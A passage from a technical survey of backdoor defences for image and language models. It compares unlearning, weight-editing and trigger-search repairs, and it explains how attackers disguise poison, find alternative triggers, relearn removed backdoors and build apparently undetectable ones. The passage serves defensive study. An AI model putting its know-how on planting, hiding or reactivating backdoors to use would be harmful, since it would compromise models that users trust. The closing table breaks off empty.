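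Zhao and colleagues add a penalty that changes during training and limits the strength of gradient ascent. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gradient ascent could remove even robust backdoors but often overshot and lowered clean accuracy. Restricting the change to one direction in weight space was more stable.

### Training clean and triggered texts to agree

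Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, replace gradient ascent with a goal that has a natural stopping point. Their method, TICU, takes a clean text x, inserts the trigger to make x', and trains the model to treat both alike. The loss is the average of

CE(p, y) + [KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)] + 0.1·[1 − cos(h(x), h(x'))] + 0.05·‖θ − θ₀‖²

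Here y is the true label, p and q are the model's predictions for x and x', and h is the model's internal representation of a text. θ stands for the current weights and θ₀ for the weights before the repair. The loss is therefore lower when the model answers correctly on clean texts, makes the same predictions for x and x', represents the two texts similarly, and keeps its weights close to θ₀.

Suppose the model assigns a clean film review a 90% probability of "negative" and 10% of "positive", and adding the trigger changes these to 5% and 95%. The two KL terms then add up to about 4.4. They fall to zero only when the predictions match, which in the toy model means w = 0. Pushing w below zero would raise the loss again.

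A standard inequality guarantees that if KL(p ‖ q) is at most ε, no class's probability can differ between p and q by more than √(ε/2). With ε = 0.02, the limit is 10 percentage points. This guarantee covers only texts and triggers for which the divergence is that small, and Chapagain and colleagues do not claim it for triggers not used in training.

A defender using TICU must recover the trigger from poisoned data but need not know it in advance. An existing detector, CUBE, groups the texts by their internal representations and flags small, tight clusters. The defender then looks for words or phrases that are unusually common in the flagged texts, or for a shared grammatical template. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how often this step went wrong.

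The tests used film reviews (SST-2), news stories (AG News) and social media posts that may contain hate speech (HSOL). The five models ranged from DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, to three models with about 7 billion. The triggers were rare words, a fixed phrase and a grammatical structure, and the attacker poisoned 10% of the texts outside the target class. The main measure was accuracy on triggered texts, compared with that of a model retrained on clean data only. The table shows results, in per cent, for five of the 45 combinations of dataset, model and trigger. The rival is the best of the other repairs for each combination.

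| Model and data | Trigger | TICU | Best rival | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, film reviews | Grammar | 79.4 | 66.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2, film reviews | Phrase | 93.7 | 91.4 | 94.0 |
| BERT, hate speech | Grammar | 74.7 | 74.4 | 74.8 |
| Llama 2, hate speech | Phrase | 89.2 | 90.4 | 95.5 |
| Mistral, news | Grammar | 46.8 | 45.9 | 78.5 |

TICU came closest to the retrained model in 30 of the 45 combinations, but many of the differences were below one point, and neither repair worked on Mistral with the grammatical trigger. The measure also penalises a method for being more accurate than the retrained model, so a few of TICU's 15 losses are not real failures.

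TICU did worse when measured by the share of texts from other classes that the trigger moved into the target class, beating the selected rival in only 17 combinations. Some of these changes are probably ordinary mistakes, especially with the grammatical trigger, which requires software to rewrite the whole text. On hate speech, the BERT model repaired with TICU still put 47.6% of triggered texts from other classes in the target class, but its accuracy on all triggered texts was almost the same as the retrained model's.

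Without the penalty on changes to the weights, the flip rate for Qwen2 on news stories with rare-word triggers rose from 9.3% to 40.9%. This is surprising because one would normally expect a penalty that keeps a model close to its backdoored version to protect the backdoor. Chapagain and colleagues suggest that the penalty stabilises training, but they did not test it at other strengths.

### When removing one backdoor weakens others

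All these methods need the trigger or a good estimate of it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked whether removing a known backdoor could also disable an unknown one. They used six models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. Eight backdoors made the models do one of the following:

- continue in French or in German
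- describe something positive or something negative
- write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- write only in capitals or only in lower case

Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". To plant the backdoors, Bouger and colleagues trained the models for 50 steps on web texts, poisoning 1% of the texts for each backdoor. To remove a backdoor, they trained for 20 more steps on fresh texts. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of these and kept the original continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. At 1,024 texts per step, removal took only about 200 triggered texts.

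In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also disabled the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost intact. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so further training alone does not explain their removal.

The fixed sentences behaved differently. Removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected "Bob" and "Alice", but removing one of these two did weaken some of the others. A small extension of the toy model can reproduce this pattern. Let two weights add up to each trigger's effect, one shared by all triggers and one of its own:

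| Backdoor | Shared weight | Own weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| German | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Bob | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Suppose a backdoor works when the total of its shared and own weights is above 4, and removing it lowers both weights equally until the total is zero. Removing German lowers each of its weights by 3, which leaves the shared weight at 1. French's total falls from 6 to 3, so it stops working, but Bob's falls from 10 to 7, so it still works. Removing French likewise disables German but not Bob. Removing Bob lowers the shared weight by 5, to −1, which reduces the French and German totals to 1 and disables both.

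Bouger and colleagues looked for such shared structure inside the models. For each attention head and feed-forward block, they measured how much a removal had changed the activations on texts with a given trigger. They then calculated the distance between these changes and those from removing that trigger's own backdoor. The smaller the distance, the lower the remaining ASR. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.88 to 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 for Gaperon (1 is a perfect correlation). The ASR typically stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

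This is weaker evidence about the cause than it seems, because two models that both ignore the French trigger will probably process texts containing it in similar ways, however they came to ignore it. Calculating the distance also requires texts with the trigger, so a defender cannot do it for an unknown backdoor.

The transfer depended on how often the known trigger appeared during removal. In tests that removed the French or the positive backdoor from the larger Llama model, raising the share of triggered texts weakened the other backdoors quickly at first and then more slowly. A higher learning rate also increased the transfer.

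### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

Bouger and colleagues propose a defence based on this result. A developer would plant harmless backdoors during pretraining (the initial training on a very large collection of text) and remove them later, hoping that this would also remove an attacker's backdoors. A user who downloads a suspect model could plant and remove backdoors in the same way.

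The Gaperon experiments come closest to testing this. Gaperon's developers planted its French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. Removing the lower-case backdoor, one of those six, reduced the ASR of both language backdoors. The effect of removal can therefore transfer between backdoors planted at different stages of training, at least for some pairs.

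The transfer should fail in several situations, such as when the attacker's trigger looks nothing like the planted ones. All the main experiments used triggers made of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any such sequence. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the transfer varied with the behaviour even though the triggers all had the same form. In one further test, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger of the positive backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the positive backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive one. They did not test triggers based on grammar or style.

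The behaviour might also be too specific, like the fixed sentences. The secret key in the experiments by Kim and colleagues is another fixed string, and it appears only in answers to requests for code. Removing a backdoor with ordinary web texts might never affect this behaviour. Finally, Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes inside the model.

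Removing the backdoors changed scores on general benchmarks very little, but the training that planted them lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.3 to 54.0. The larger Llama model's score fell only from 63.5 to 62.6. Bouger and colleagues attribute such losses to the extra training on web text, not to the backdoors, but a user who planted backdoors in a finished model would still have to accept the losses.

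Other defences use known backdoors to remove unknown ones. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that needs no knowledge of the attacker's trigger. BD-VAX (Li and Kim, 2026) trains pairs of clean and deliberately backdoored models, uses the differences between their weights to find suspicious parts of the network, and then suppresses and retrains those parts. In tests by Kim and colleagues, BD-VAX reduced the average attack success rate to 37.6% on Gemma and 27.8% on Qwen, though the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 96.5%.

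### Removing a direction from the weights

NEEDLE, the method of Kim and colleagues, requires no training but assumes that the defender has already identified the trigger. It treats the backdoor as a direction in the model's internal activations:

1. Run 100 prompts through the model with and without the trigger.
2. In each layer, average the activations over the responses and subtract one average from the other. After a small correction and scaling to length 1, the difference is the backdoor direction b.
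3. Find four directions that distinguish refusals of harmful requests from compliance.
4. Change the layer's output weights so that they no longer write anything along b but still write the same amounts along the four refusal directions.
5. Repeat this for each layer from the 12th to the 34th, correcting small shifts in the refusal directions on the way.

The change in step 4 is

W' = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

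where W is the weight matrix and u is the part of b at right angles to the refusal directions. In a two-dimensional example, let refusal be the direction (1, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8), and one column of W be (2, 1). Then u = (0, 0.8), and the column becomes (2, −1.5). Its component along b is now 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, while its refusal component is still 2. Removing b in the simplest way would have given (0.8, −0.6) and cut the refusal component by more than half.

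In Gemma with the insult backdoor, removing b without this precaution raised the rate of harmful responses by 14.0 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the full method. This simpler version left the attack success rate at 100% when Kim and colleagues estimated b from activations at the prompt's last token instead of across the whole response.

The next table gives averages over the six attacks. Capability loss is the relative fall in benchmark scores in per cent, and a negative number means the scores rose. The change in harmful responses is in percentage points. CROW fine-tunes the model on clean examples while making consecutive layers behave more consistently.

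| Repair | ASR, Gemma | ASR, Qwen | Capability loss, Gemma / Qwen | Change in harmful responses, Gemma / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 99.1 | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3 | 65.4 | −0.8 / −2.0 | +1.4 / −2.4 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger | 29.4 | 29.6 | −0.7 / −1.9 | +6.0 / +3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0 | 63.3 | 14.8 / 4.5 | +19.8 / +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6 | 27.8 | −1.6 / −3.9 | +6.5 / +1.4 |
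| NEEDLE | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.5 / 0.7 | +4.0 / −3.7 |

NEEDLE reduced the ASR of the code backdoor to 0% in all four tests, whereas fine-tuning with the trigger left it at 84% or higher. NEEDLE was weakest against the refusal backdoor on Qwen, where the ASR remained at 11.5% and 15.5%. The backdoor direction there lies mostly within the refusal directions that the method protects, so u is short and retains little of b. Fine-tuning with the trigger reduced both figures to 0.5%, so neither repair is best for every behaviour. Kim and colleagues did not test whether later fine-tuning could restore a removed backdoor.

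### Searching for a trigger and damping neurons

DeCNIP, a method by Li, Han and colleagues, searches for a trigger when the defender doesn't know it. It is designed for backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. The search starts with a sequence of three exclamation marks in front of a harmful prompt. It repeatedly replaces parts of the sequence and keeps the replacements that make the model respond more as it does to harmless prompts.

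The triggers it found were mostly meaningless strings that did not resemble the original ones, yet they worked about as well. Fragments of the real triggers also worked. On a Llama 2 model with the trigger "BadMagic", the full word succeeded on 35 of 50 harmful prompts, "BadMag" on 33 and "Magic" on 18.

These results do not prove that the search finds the backdoor. Its procedure comes from GCG, a method for finding strings that make models without backdoors answer harmful requests, so some of the strings may exploit that general weakness instead. Li, Han and colleagues kept only strings that reached 90% of the original trigger's ASR, which partly explains why the found triggers worked so well. A defender who does not know the original trigger could not set that threshold.

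The defender then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful prompts that contain a found trigger with its average on harmful and harmless prompts that don't. If the trigger makes a neuron much more active, or reverses the sign of its activation, DeCNIP multiplies that neuron's weights by a small number. DeCNIP changed about 0.1% of neurons. Across five models and four attacks, the average ASR with the original triggers fell from 65.2% to 2.5%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. Llama 2 had the highest remaining average, 10.5%. On the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the ASR fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

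### Unlearning what a detector flags

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) detects triggered texts when they reach the model. Its detector learns which features clean texts produce inside the model. It then flags any text whose features are far from those, or change from layer to layer mostly in a single direction. On average, it missed 6.3% of triggered texts and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. STRIP, which worked well on images, missed 85.3% of triggered texts.

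The flagged texts then serve to repair the model. DUP freezes the existing weights and trains low-rank adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers to train instead of about 16.8 million. The loss is

L = −λ₁·KL(student ‖ teacher) on flagged texts + λ₂·CE on clean texts

The teacher is the backdoored model, the student is the same model with adapters, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The student learns to differ from the teacher whenever the trigger is present.

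On film reviews, DUP reduced the ASR of four attacks on four models to between 0% and 5.8%, with clean accuracy between 83.5% and 92.0% afterwards. However, the loss rewards any answer that differs from the teacher's, so it has the same weakness as gradient ascent. Some of the results look like trigger shifting. One repaired Qwen model misclassified 16.5% of clean reviews but never put a triggered review in the target class by mistake. A model that ignored the trigger would probably make at least a few such mistakes. Accuracy on triggered texts would show whether trigger shifting occurred, but Hu and colleagues report only clean accuracy and ASR for the repaired models.

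### Mixing the weights of two models

In 2022, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues introduced fine-mixing, which uses a second model to dilute the backdoor. According to Hu and colleagues, the defender blends the suspect model's weights with those of the clean pretrained model it came from, then fine-tunes the result on a small set of clean examples. Unlike mixing inputs, this method does not require changing the training texts.

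In the toy model, an even blend of w = 6 and w = 0 gives w = 3, and the model again classifies the patched cat as a cat. Blending also weakens what the suspect model learned about its task, so fine-tuning has to follow. Real networks are not linear, so halving every weight's change does not necessarily halve the backdoor's effect. The method also requires a clean model with the same architecture. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, as Gaperon's developers deliberately did with their own, the user may have no such model.

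The methods differ most in what the defender must already know or have:

| Method | Must the defender know the trigger? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | No | Clean examples |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger | Yes | Clean examples that would set off the behaviour |
| Gradient ascent | Yes, or have triggered examples | Clean, labelled texts |
| TICU | No, if a detector can recover it | The poisoned data and clean, labelled texts |
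| Removing a planted backdoor | No | Further training on a large amount of text |
| NEEDLE | Yes | Harmless and harmful prompts |
| DeCNIP | No, but the tests used its success rate | Harmless and harmful prompts |
| DUP | No, if a detector can flag triggered texts | Clean, labelled texts |
| Fine-mixing | No | A clean version of the model and clean examples |

Even a defender who knows the trigger may not know every pattern that activates the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that other triggers still worked in image models after unlearning had disabled the original one.

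## Do the defences survive an attacker who plans for them?

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker does not plan for the defence. An attacker who does can design poison that the defence misses, look for another trigger after the user has repaired the model, or influence a later round of training. A defence that withstands one of these strategies can still fail against another.

### Poison designed to look ordinary

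Many defences look for something unusual about triggered images, such as predictions that stay the same under noise. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, describe three tricks that make such signs weaker:

- The attacker adds some triggered images with their correct labels, so that the trigger does not always mean the target class.
- The training images contain only part of the trigger, and the attacker uses all of it at test time.
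- The result depends on the image's true class, or on the trigger's strength, as well as on the trigger. Source-specific triggers, which work only on certain classes, are one example.

Two attacks by Qi, Xie and colleagues, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, train the model on partial triggers and include triggered images with correct labels. Adap-Blend cuts a faint overlay into pieces for training, then uses the whole overlay at higher opacity in the attack. Adap-Patch trains the model on several small patches, then combines them in the attack.

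The toy classifier shows why the combination works. Suppose the training set contains cats with half a trigger, so m(x) = 0.5, and the attacker labels half of them "bird" and half "cat". If their content scores are 5 for "cat" and 1 for "bird", training raises w only until both classes are equally likely, at w = 8, where 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5. A cat with the full trigger then scores 9 for "bird", a lead of 4. A clean bird with content scores of 5 for "bird" and 1 for "cat" has the same lead, so noise changes the two predictions about equally easily. An ordinary attack has no correctly labelled triggered images to limit w, so the trigger becomes conspicuously strong.

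The disguise can weaken the attack. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Mo and colleagues, either trick alone left the attack success rate (ASR) at 100%, but the two together reduced it to 69.7%. On traffic signs, the ASR stayed at 100%.

TED-LaST detects triggered images by tracking them through the network's layers. At each layer, it ranks a set of clean reference images by their distance from the new image and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. A clean image of a bird might have ranks of 12, 4, 1 and 1 in four successive layers, because it is near other birds throughout. A triggered image of a cat that the model classifies as a bird starts among the cats and ends among the birds, so its ranks might be 60, 35, 9 and 1.

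An earlier version, TED, compared these paths with those of clean images from all classes. TED-LaST compares them only with those of clean images from the predicted class, and gives more weight to layers where that class is clearly separate from the others.

The next table shows the percentage of triggered CIFAR-10 images that each detector found, calculated from the published precision and F1 scores. SCAn looks for unusual feature distributions within a class, and TeCo checks how consistently the model responds as an image becomes more corrupted. In the last column, the training images contain partial triggers, and the target class depends on the image's true class and the trigger's strength.

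| Detector | Plain patch | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch | Partial trigger, varying target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 99 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| SCAn | 80 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| TeCo | 18 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| TED | 91 | 57 | 70 | 44 |
| TED-LaST | 99 | 93 | 91 | 80 |

STRIP found nearly every plain patch but almost none of the disguised triggers. TED-LaST did much better, but it only flags triggered inputs without repairing the model, so any triggered image it misses can still activate the backdoor. It also needs 200 clean, labelled images per class. For the 65 classes of OfficeHome, that would be 13,000 images, which a user of model adaptation does not have.

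False alarms would be common in practice. In the Adap-Blend test, TED-LaST wrongly flagged about 6% of the clean images. Half the test images contained a trigger, but if only one in 100 did, about six in seven flags would be false alarms. The attacks in the main experiments also were not designed to evade TED-LaST itself, for example by training the model to give triggered images the same path as clean ones.

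Zhang and colleagues tested an attack on their own defence, T-Core, as well as attacks designed to evade older methods. On ten ImageNet classes, T-Core cut the ASR of TaCT, a source-specific attack, from 95.0% to 3.3% and that of Adap-Blend from 24.1% to 1.9%. Adap-Patch fell from 6.5% to 2.5%, but it hardly worked even without the defence. Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch were stronger on traffic signs, with undefended ASRs of 69.7% and 28.2% in one experiment. T-Core reduced the ASRs of all three attacks to below 2% on that dataset.

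The trigger described earlier, which Zhang and colleagues designed to fool T-Core's selection of trusted images, was more dangerous and defeated the defence when it could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels. With a limit of 8 levels, one poisoned image entered the initial trusted set and the ASR was 13.4%. A 16-level change is still fainter than a Hello Kitty overlay at 20% opacity, which can change a pixel by up to 51 levels.

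T-Core withstood attacks designed to evade other defences, but failed against a strong attack designed to evade T-Core. Borgnia and colleagues found that most kinds of data augmentation were also less effective against attackers who knew about the defence. DiffAdapt assumes that poisoned classes are unusually stable, and this assumption has not yet been tested against an informed attacker.

### Finding another trigger after a repair

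A low attack success rate after a repair shows that the original trigger has stopped working. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* examines whether other patterns can still activate the backdoor, using the idea of a backdoor direction in feature space.

This direction, d, is the trigger-activated change described earlier (the average difference between the features of images with and without the trigger), scaled to length 1. In the toy classifier, the trigger changes only the trigger feature, so d points along that feature.

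To test whether d captured the trigger's effect, the researchers moved the features of 100 clean images along d without changing the images. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance the trigger would move the features, and to close to 100% at the full distance.

The attacker then looks for a small change to each image that maximises

−CE(f(x), t) + β·⟨φ(x), d⟩

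Here CE is the classification loss for the target class t, φ(x) is the image's features, and β sets how strongly the search favours the backdoor direction. The table shows the success rates (%) of the original and alternative triggers on CIFAR-10 after repair with BAN or Neural Attention Distillation (NAD). The Input-Aware attack generates a different trigger for each image.

| Attack | BAN, original | BAN, alternative | NAD, original | NAD, alternative |
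|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Blend | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-Aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

Both repairs worked well against the original triggers. Clean models also score about 10% in this test, probably because it includes images that belong to the target class.

The high figures for the alternative triggers are harder to interpret, because optimised changes can also fool a network that has never had a backdoor. The natural control would be to run the same search on clean models, with the same limit on pixel changes. The paper does not report this control, and it tests clean models only with the original triggers, which have almost no effect on them.

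The size of the changes is also unclear. The main text gives a limit of 32 brightness levels, an appendix gives a default of 8, and the results for BAN and NAD are reported without specifying which applies. An attacker allowed 32 levels can make changes large enough to fool even a model with no backdoor.

Several other results are consistent with the search finding ordinary adversarial examples. Before any repair, a plain search that ignored d succeeded at least as often as the guided search in all twelve comparisons on ResNet-18 at 32 levels. With BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, for instance, the plain search succeeded 93.2% of the time and the guided search 89.5%. The researchers also fine-tuned models on alternative triggers with the correct labels and repeated the search. For three of the four CIFAR-10 attacks, newly calculated changes of at most 8 levels still succeeded more than 95% of the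 time. Brief training on a fixed set of adversarial examples often leaves a network vulnerable to new ones, even if it has no backdoor.

Movement along d does not prove that an image used the backdoor. The direction leads from ordinary images towards images that the model puts in the target class, so making a cat look more like a bird could move its features the same way. The paper also defines the "backdoor region" as all the features that the model assigns to the target class. This region includes real birds, and a clean model has one too, so an image can reach it without the backdoor.

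Aiming the same search at the other nine classes would help show how much the backdoor contributes. If the search succeeded as often for them, the backdoor would probably contribute little. An attacker also has to calculate the alternative triggers separately for each image, using the repaired model's weights. The paper acknowledges that a single pattern that worked on many images and models would be stronger evidence.

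Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, keep the original trigger and search for one small change to it that works on all images. In the toy model, a repair that lowers w from 6 to 3 leaves the patched cat with a "bird" score of 4, below its "cat" score of 5. If the attacker changes the patch so that m(x) = 1.5, the "bird" score rises to 5.5 and the model again classifies the cat as a bird.

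The attacker does not always need the repaired model's weights. In one version of the attack, the attacker only queries the model and tries random changes to the trigger. In another, the attacker repairs copies of the backdoored model with known defences and finds a change that works on those copies. This is realistic when the attacker supplied the starting model and so has a copy. Zhu and colleagues tested nine attacks and eight defences and report that they could reactivate the backdoors in image classifiers and in CLIP. As with the alternative triggers, the important comparison is how much more often a changed trigger fools a repaired model than a clean model.

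They also measured how much of a backdoor remains inside a repaired model. Their backdoor existence coefficient uses the neurons that responded most to the trigger in the backdoored model. For each layer, it compares how similar these neurons' activations on triggered images are between two models:

(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

S_repaired is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models, and S_clean is the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored one. If S_repaired is 0.8 and S_clean is 0.3, the result is (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. The coefficient is the average over all layers, and it is 0 for the clean model and 1 for the backdoored model. It stayed high after repairs that had cut the ASR almost to zero.

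The difference may not come entirely from the backdoor. A repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, and many of them change little during repair. Its activations may therefore resemble the backdoored model's more than those of a separately trained clean model, even in neurons that no longer affect the answer.

### Relearning from a few poisoned images

An attacker who can influence later training may not need a new trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They repaired backdoored classifiers with five methods, including ANP, FT-SAM and FST, and then trained the repaired models for five more passes over 1,000 images. Most of these images were clean. There were less than 1% as many poisoned images as in the original attack, or fewer than 25 if the attacker had originally poisoned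 5% of CIFAR-10.

The backdoor returned quickly after every repair. On average, the ASR recovered by about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST. A clean model kept a low ASR after the same training, so the poisoned images alone could not have planted the backdoor that fast. This control makes the evidence for a surviving backdoor much stronger here than in the experiments with alternative triggers.

One repair tested by Min and colleagues did last. They fine-tuned the backdoored model on images with the real trigger and correct labels, and its attack success rate (ASR) stayed low after the extra training.

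A small extension of the toy classifier can explain the difference. Let w be the product of two weights, u and v, where u measures how strongly the early layers detect the patch and v measures how strongly the final layer responds. A backdoored model with u = v = 2.45 has w ≈ 6. Pruning could set v to 0, which disables the backdoor but leaves u at 2.45.

During training, the size of each update to v is proportional to u. If a clean model has u = v = 0.1, the first patched cat labelled "bird" changes v about 25 times as much in the pruned model as in the clean one. Training on patched cats with their true labels lowers u and v together, so it removes both the detector and the response.

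Min and colleagues explain their results in terms of the straight path between the repaired and backdoored models' weights. Fine-tuning with the real trigger moved the model further from the backdoored one along this path than the other repairs did. Their proposed remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), tries to achieve the same effect without knowing the trigger:

1. Reconstruct a likely trigger and add it to images with correct labels.
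2. Create a temporary model by blending the weights of the repaired and backdoored models.
3. Calculate how the temporary model's weights should change to classify these images correctly.
4. Apply that change to the repaired model.

In the toy model, a repaired network with w = 1 gives the patched cat only a 5% probability of being a bird, so training on its true label barely changes w. A model halfway back to w = 6 has w = 3.5 and gives "bird" a probability of 38%. Training at that point pushes w down about eight times as strongly, so PAM can keep lowering w after ordinary training has nearly stopped.

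Min and colleagues report that models repaired with PAM kept a low attack success rate after retraining in various settings. However, PAM depends on how well the defender can reconstruct the trigger. The backdoor returned after BTI-DBF, another repair that uses reconstructed triggers, so reconstructing the trigger is not enough to make a repair last.

Min and colleagues also developed an attack that imitates retraining without changing the repaired model's weights. A small network learns to alter each image by up to 16 brightness levels, so that the repaired model responds to it as a retrained copy would respond to the original. The first version also worked on clean models, so they penalised alterations that worked on the model they had fine-tuned with the real trigger, which served as a substitute for a clean one. The attacker needs only queries to use the alterations on the repaired model,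 but the small network's training formula also requires outputs from a retrained copy.

Relearning is a practical risk for anyone who repairs a starting model and then adapts it on data from an untrusted supplier. If the model and the data were poisoned with the same trigger, a few poisoned images may be enough to restore the backdoor that the repair removed. T-Core repairs the model and selects the data together, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues it kept the ASR below 10% in this case. Min and colleagues used labelled images, but unlabelled birds with the trigger could have a similar effect in model adaptation, since their pseudo-labels also push w upwards.

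Attackers can exploit relearning. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes a backdoor that is dormant when the user receives the model. The trigger has no effect at that stage, so measuring the attack success rate (ASR) does not reveal the backdoor. Later fine-tuning activates it, and by then it is difficult to trace to the attacker.

### Backdoors that may be impossible to detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, a simple network with one hidden layer can be backdoored so that no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish it from a clean one. This holds even if the defender can see every weight and all the training data.

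In the clean network, each hidden unit i computes max(0, g_i·x), where x is the input and the weights g_i are random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1. The attacker draws them instead from

N(0, I + θνν^T)

where ν is a secret direction of length 1 that involves only a few of the inputs. Along ν, the weights have variance 1 + θ. If θ = 3, they are typically twice as large in that direction as in any other. Adding a multiple of ν to an input therefore moves the hidden units further than the same amount of change elsewhere, which can push the output over the threshold for the attacker's class.

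To detect the backdoor, the defender has to notice that the weights vary unusually along an unknown direction with few non-zero entries, a problem called sparse PCA. The proof assumes that this problem is hard, which would follow from a conjecture that hidden groups of connected points are hard to find in large random graphs. The proof also requires hidden-layer weights that are drawn at random and never trained, so it doesn't cover the networks that people adapt.

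Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, applied the idea to ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Their attacker works as follows:

1. Train a model normally, with an extra layer before the output.
2. Find a direction in that layer that separates a source class from the target class, and keep only its largest entries.
3. Change the layer's weights so that they vary more along this direction.
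4. Merge the extra layer into the output layer, which restores the original architecture.
5. Calculate an input trigger that moves images of the source class along the direction.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can detect the changed weights. The original proof no longer applies, because trained weights do not follow a known random distribution and the direction is no longer random. A defender could even estimate the direction. The conjecture assumes that the defender has no clean model for comparison and cannot train one, as might happen when a customer pays another company to do the training. It covers only the weights, so the trigger itself may be detectable.

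*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), by Choudhary and colleagues, offers a proof of undetectability for pretrained image classifiers. According to Eggen and colleagues, the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model with random noise added, not with the clean model itself. The proof also depends on the ReLU activation function, which many newer networks do not use.

Eggen and colleagues tested the same triggers on clean models, a control that the experiments with alternative triggers lacked. The next table shows the results as percentages for five pairs of classes. In clipping, the defender limits the size of the largest weights as tightly as possible without losing more than 5% of clean accuracy.

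| Model | Source → target | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored | ASR after clipping | Clean accuracy, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ship → truck | 33 | 93 | 92 | 94 → 91 |
| ResNet-18 | Deer → horse | 64 | 90 | 89 | 94 → 89 |
| ResNet-18 | Lymphocytes → debris | 27 | 88 | 35 | 93 → 87 |
| Transformer | Basophil → eosinophil | 0 | 89 | 92 | 99 → 99 |
| Transformer | Car → truck | 91 | 95 | 95 | 95 → 94 |

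The backdoor made the trigger much more effective in some cases, but for cars and trucks the trigger worked almost as well without it. Eggen and colleagues conclude that none of the defences neutralised the backdoor without ruining the model. Yet clipping cut the attack success rate for lymphocytes from 88% to 35%, close to the 27% measured on a clean model. They also call the loss of clean accuracy minimal, although one ResNet-18 model fell from 93% to 84%, a drop that a customer who knew what accuracy to expect would notice.

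A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Eggen and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning would remove their backdoor, because it eventually amounts to retraining the model. Methods such as AdaptGuard and SSDA can also be applied without first detecting a backdoor.

All the weights changed by this backdoor are in the output layer, so a user who replaces that layer for a new task discards them. SHOT, however, freezes the output layer during adaptation and would leave them in place.

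## How far can the published results be compared?

Results for the same defence can differ widely between papers. In one comparison, FT-SAM did not change the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets on traffic signs, while in another it reduced the ASR to close to zero. Such differences are hard to explain because most researchers train their own backdoored models and choose their own settings.

### What researchers usually test

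Abad and colleagues collected 183 papers on defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on security and AI. Researchers tested over 73% of the defences on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 5% reported how long the defence took to run. The five most common attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier.

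The review also criticises researchers for almost never testing against attackers who know the defence, but by its own count 58% of defences were tested this way. That count does not measure how strong the attacks were.

### Results on harder data

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks and four networks, which took over 170 days of computing time. The two methods that did well on MNIST were Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and PDB, which plants its own harmless backdoor to override the attacker's. Both held the attack success rate (ASR) to about 10% to 18% and kept clean accuracy above 90%.

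The next table gives average results, in per cent, on harder data with 5% of the images poisoned. Metasift selects training images that are probably clean, and Spectral Signatures filters out images with unusual features. I-BAU is a form of adversarial unlearning. Trap and Replace is meant to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, ASR | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K, ASR | ImageNet-1K, clean accuracy |
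|---|---|---|---|---|
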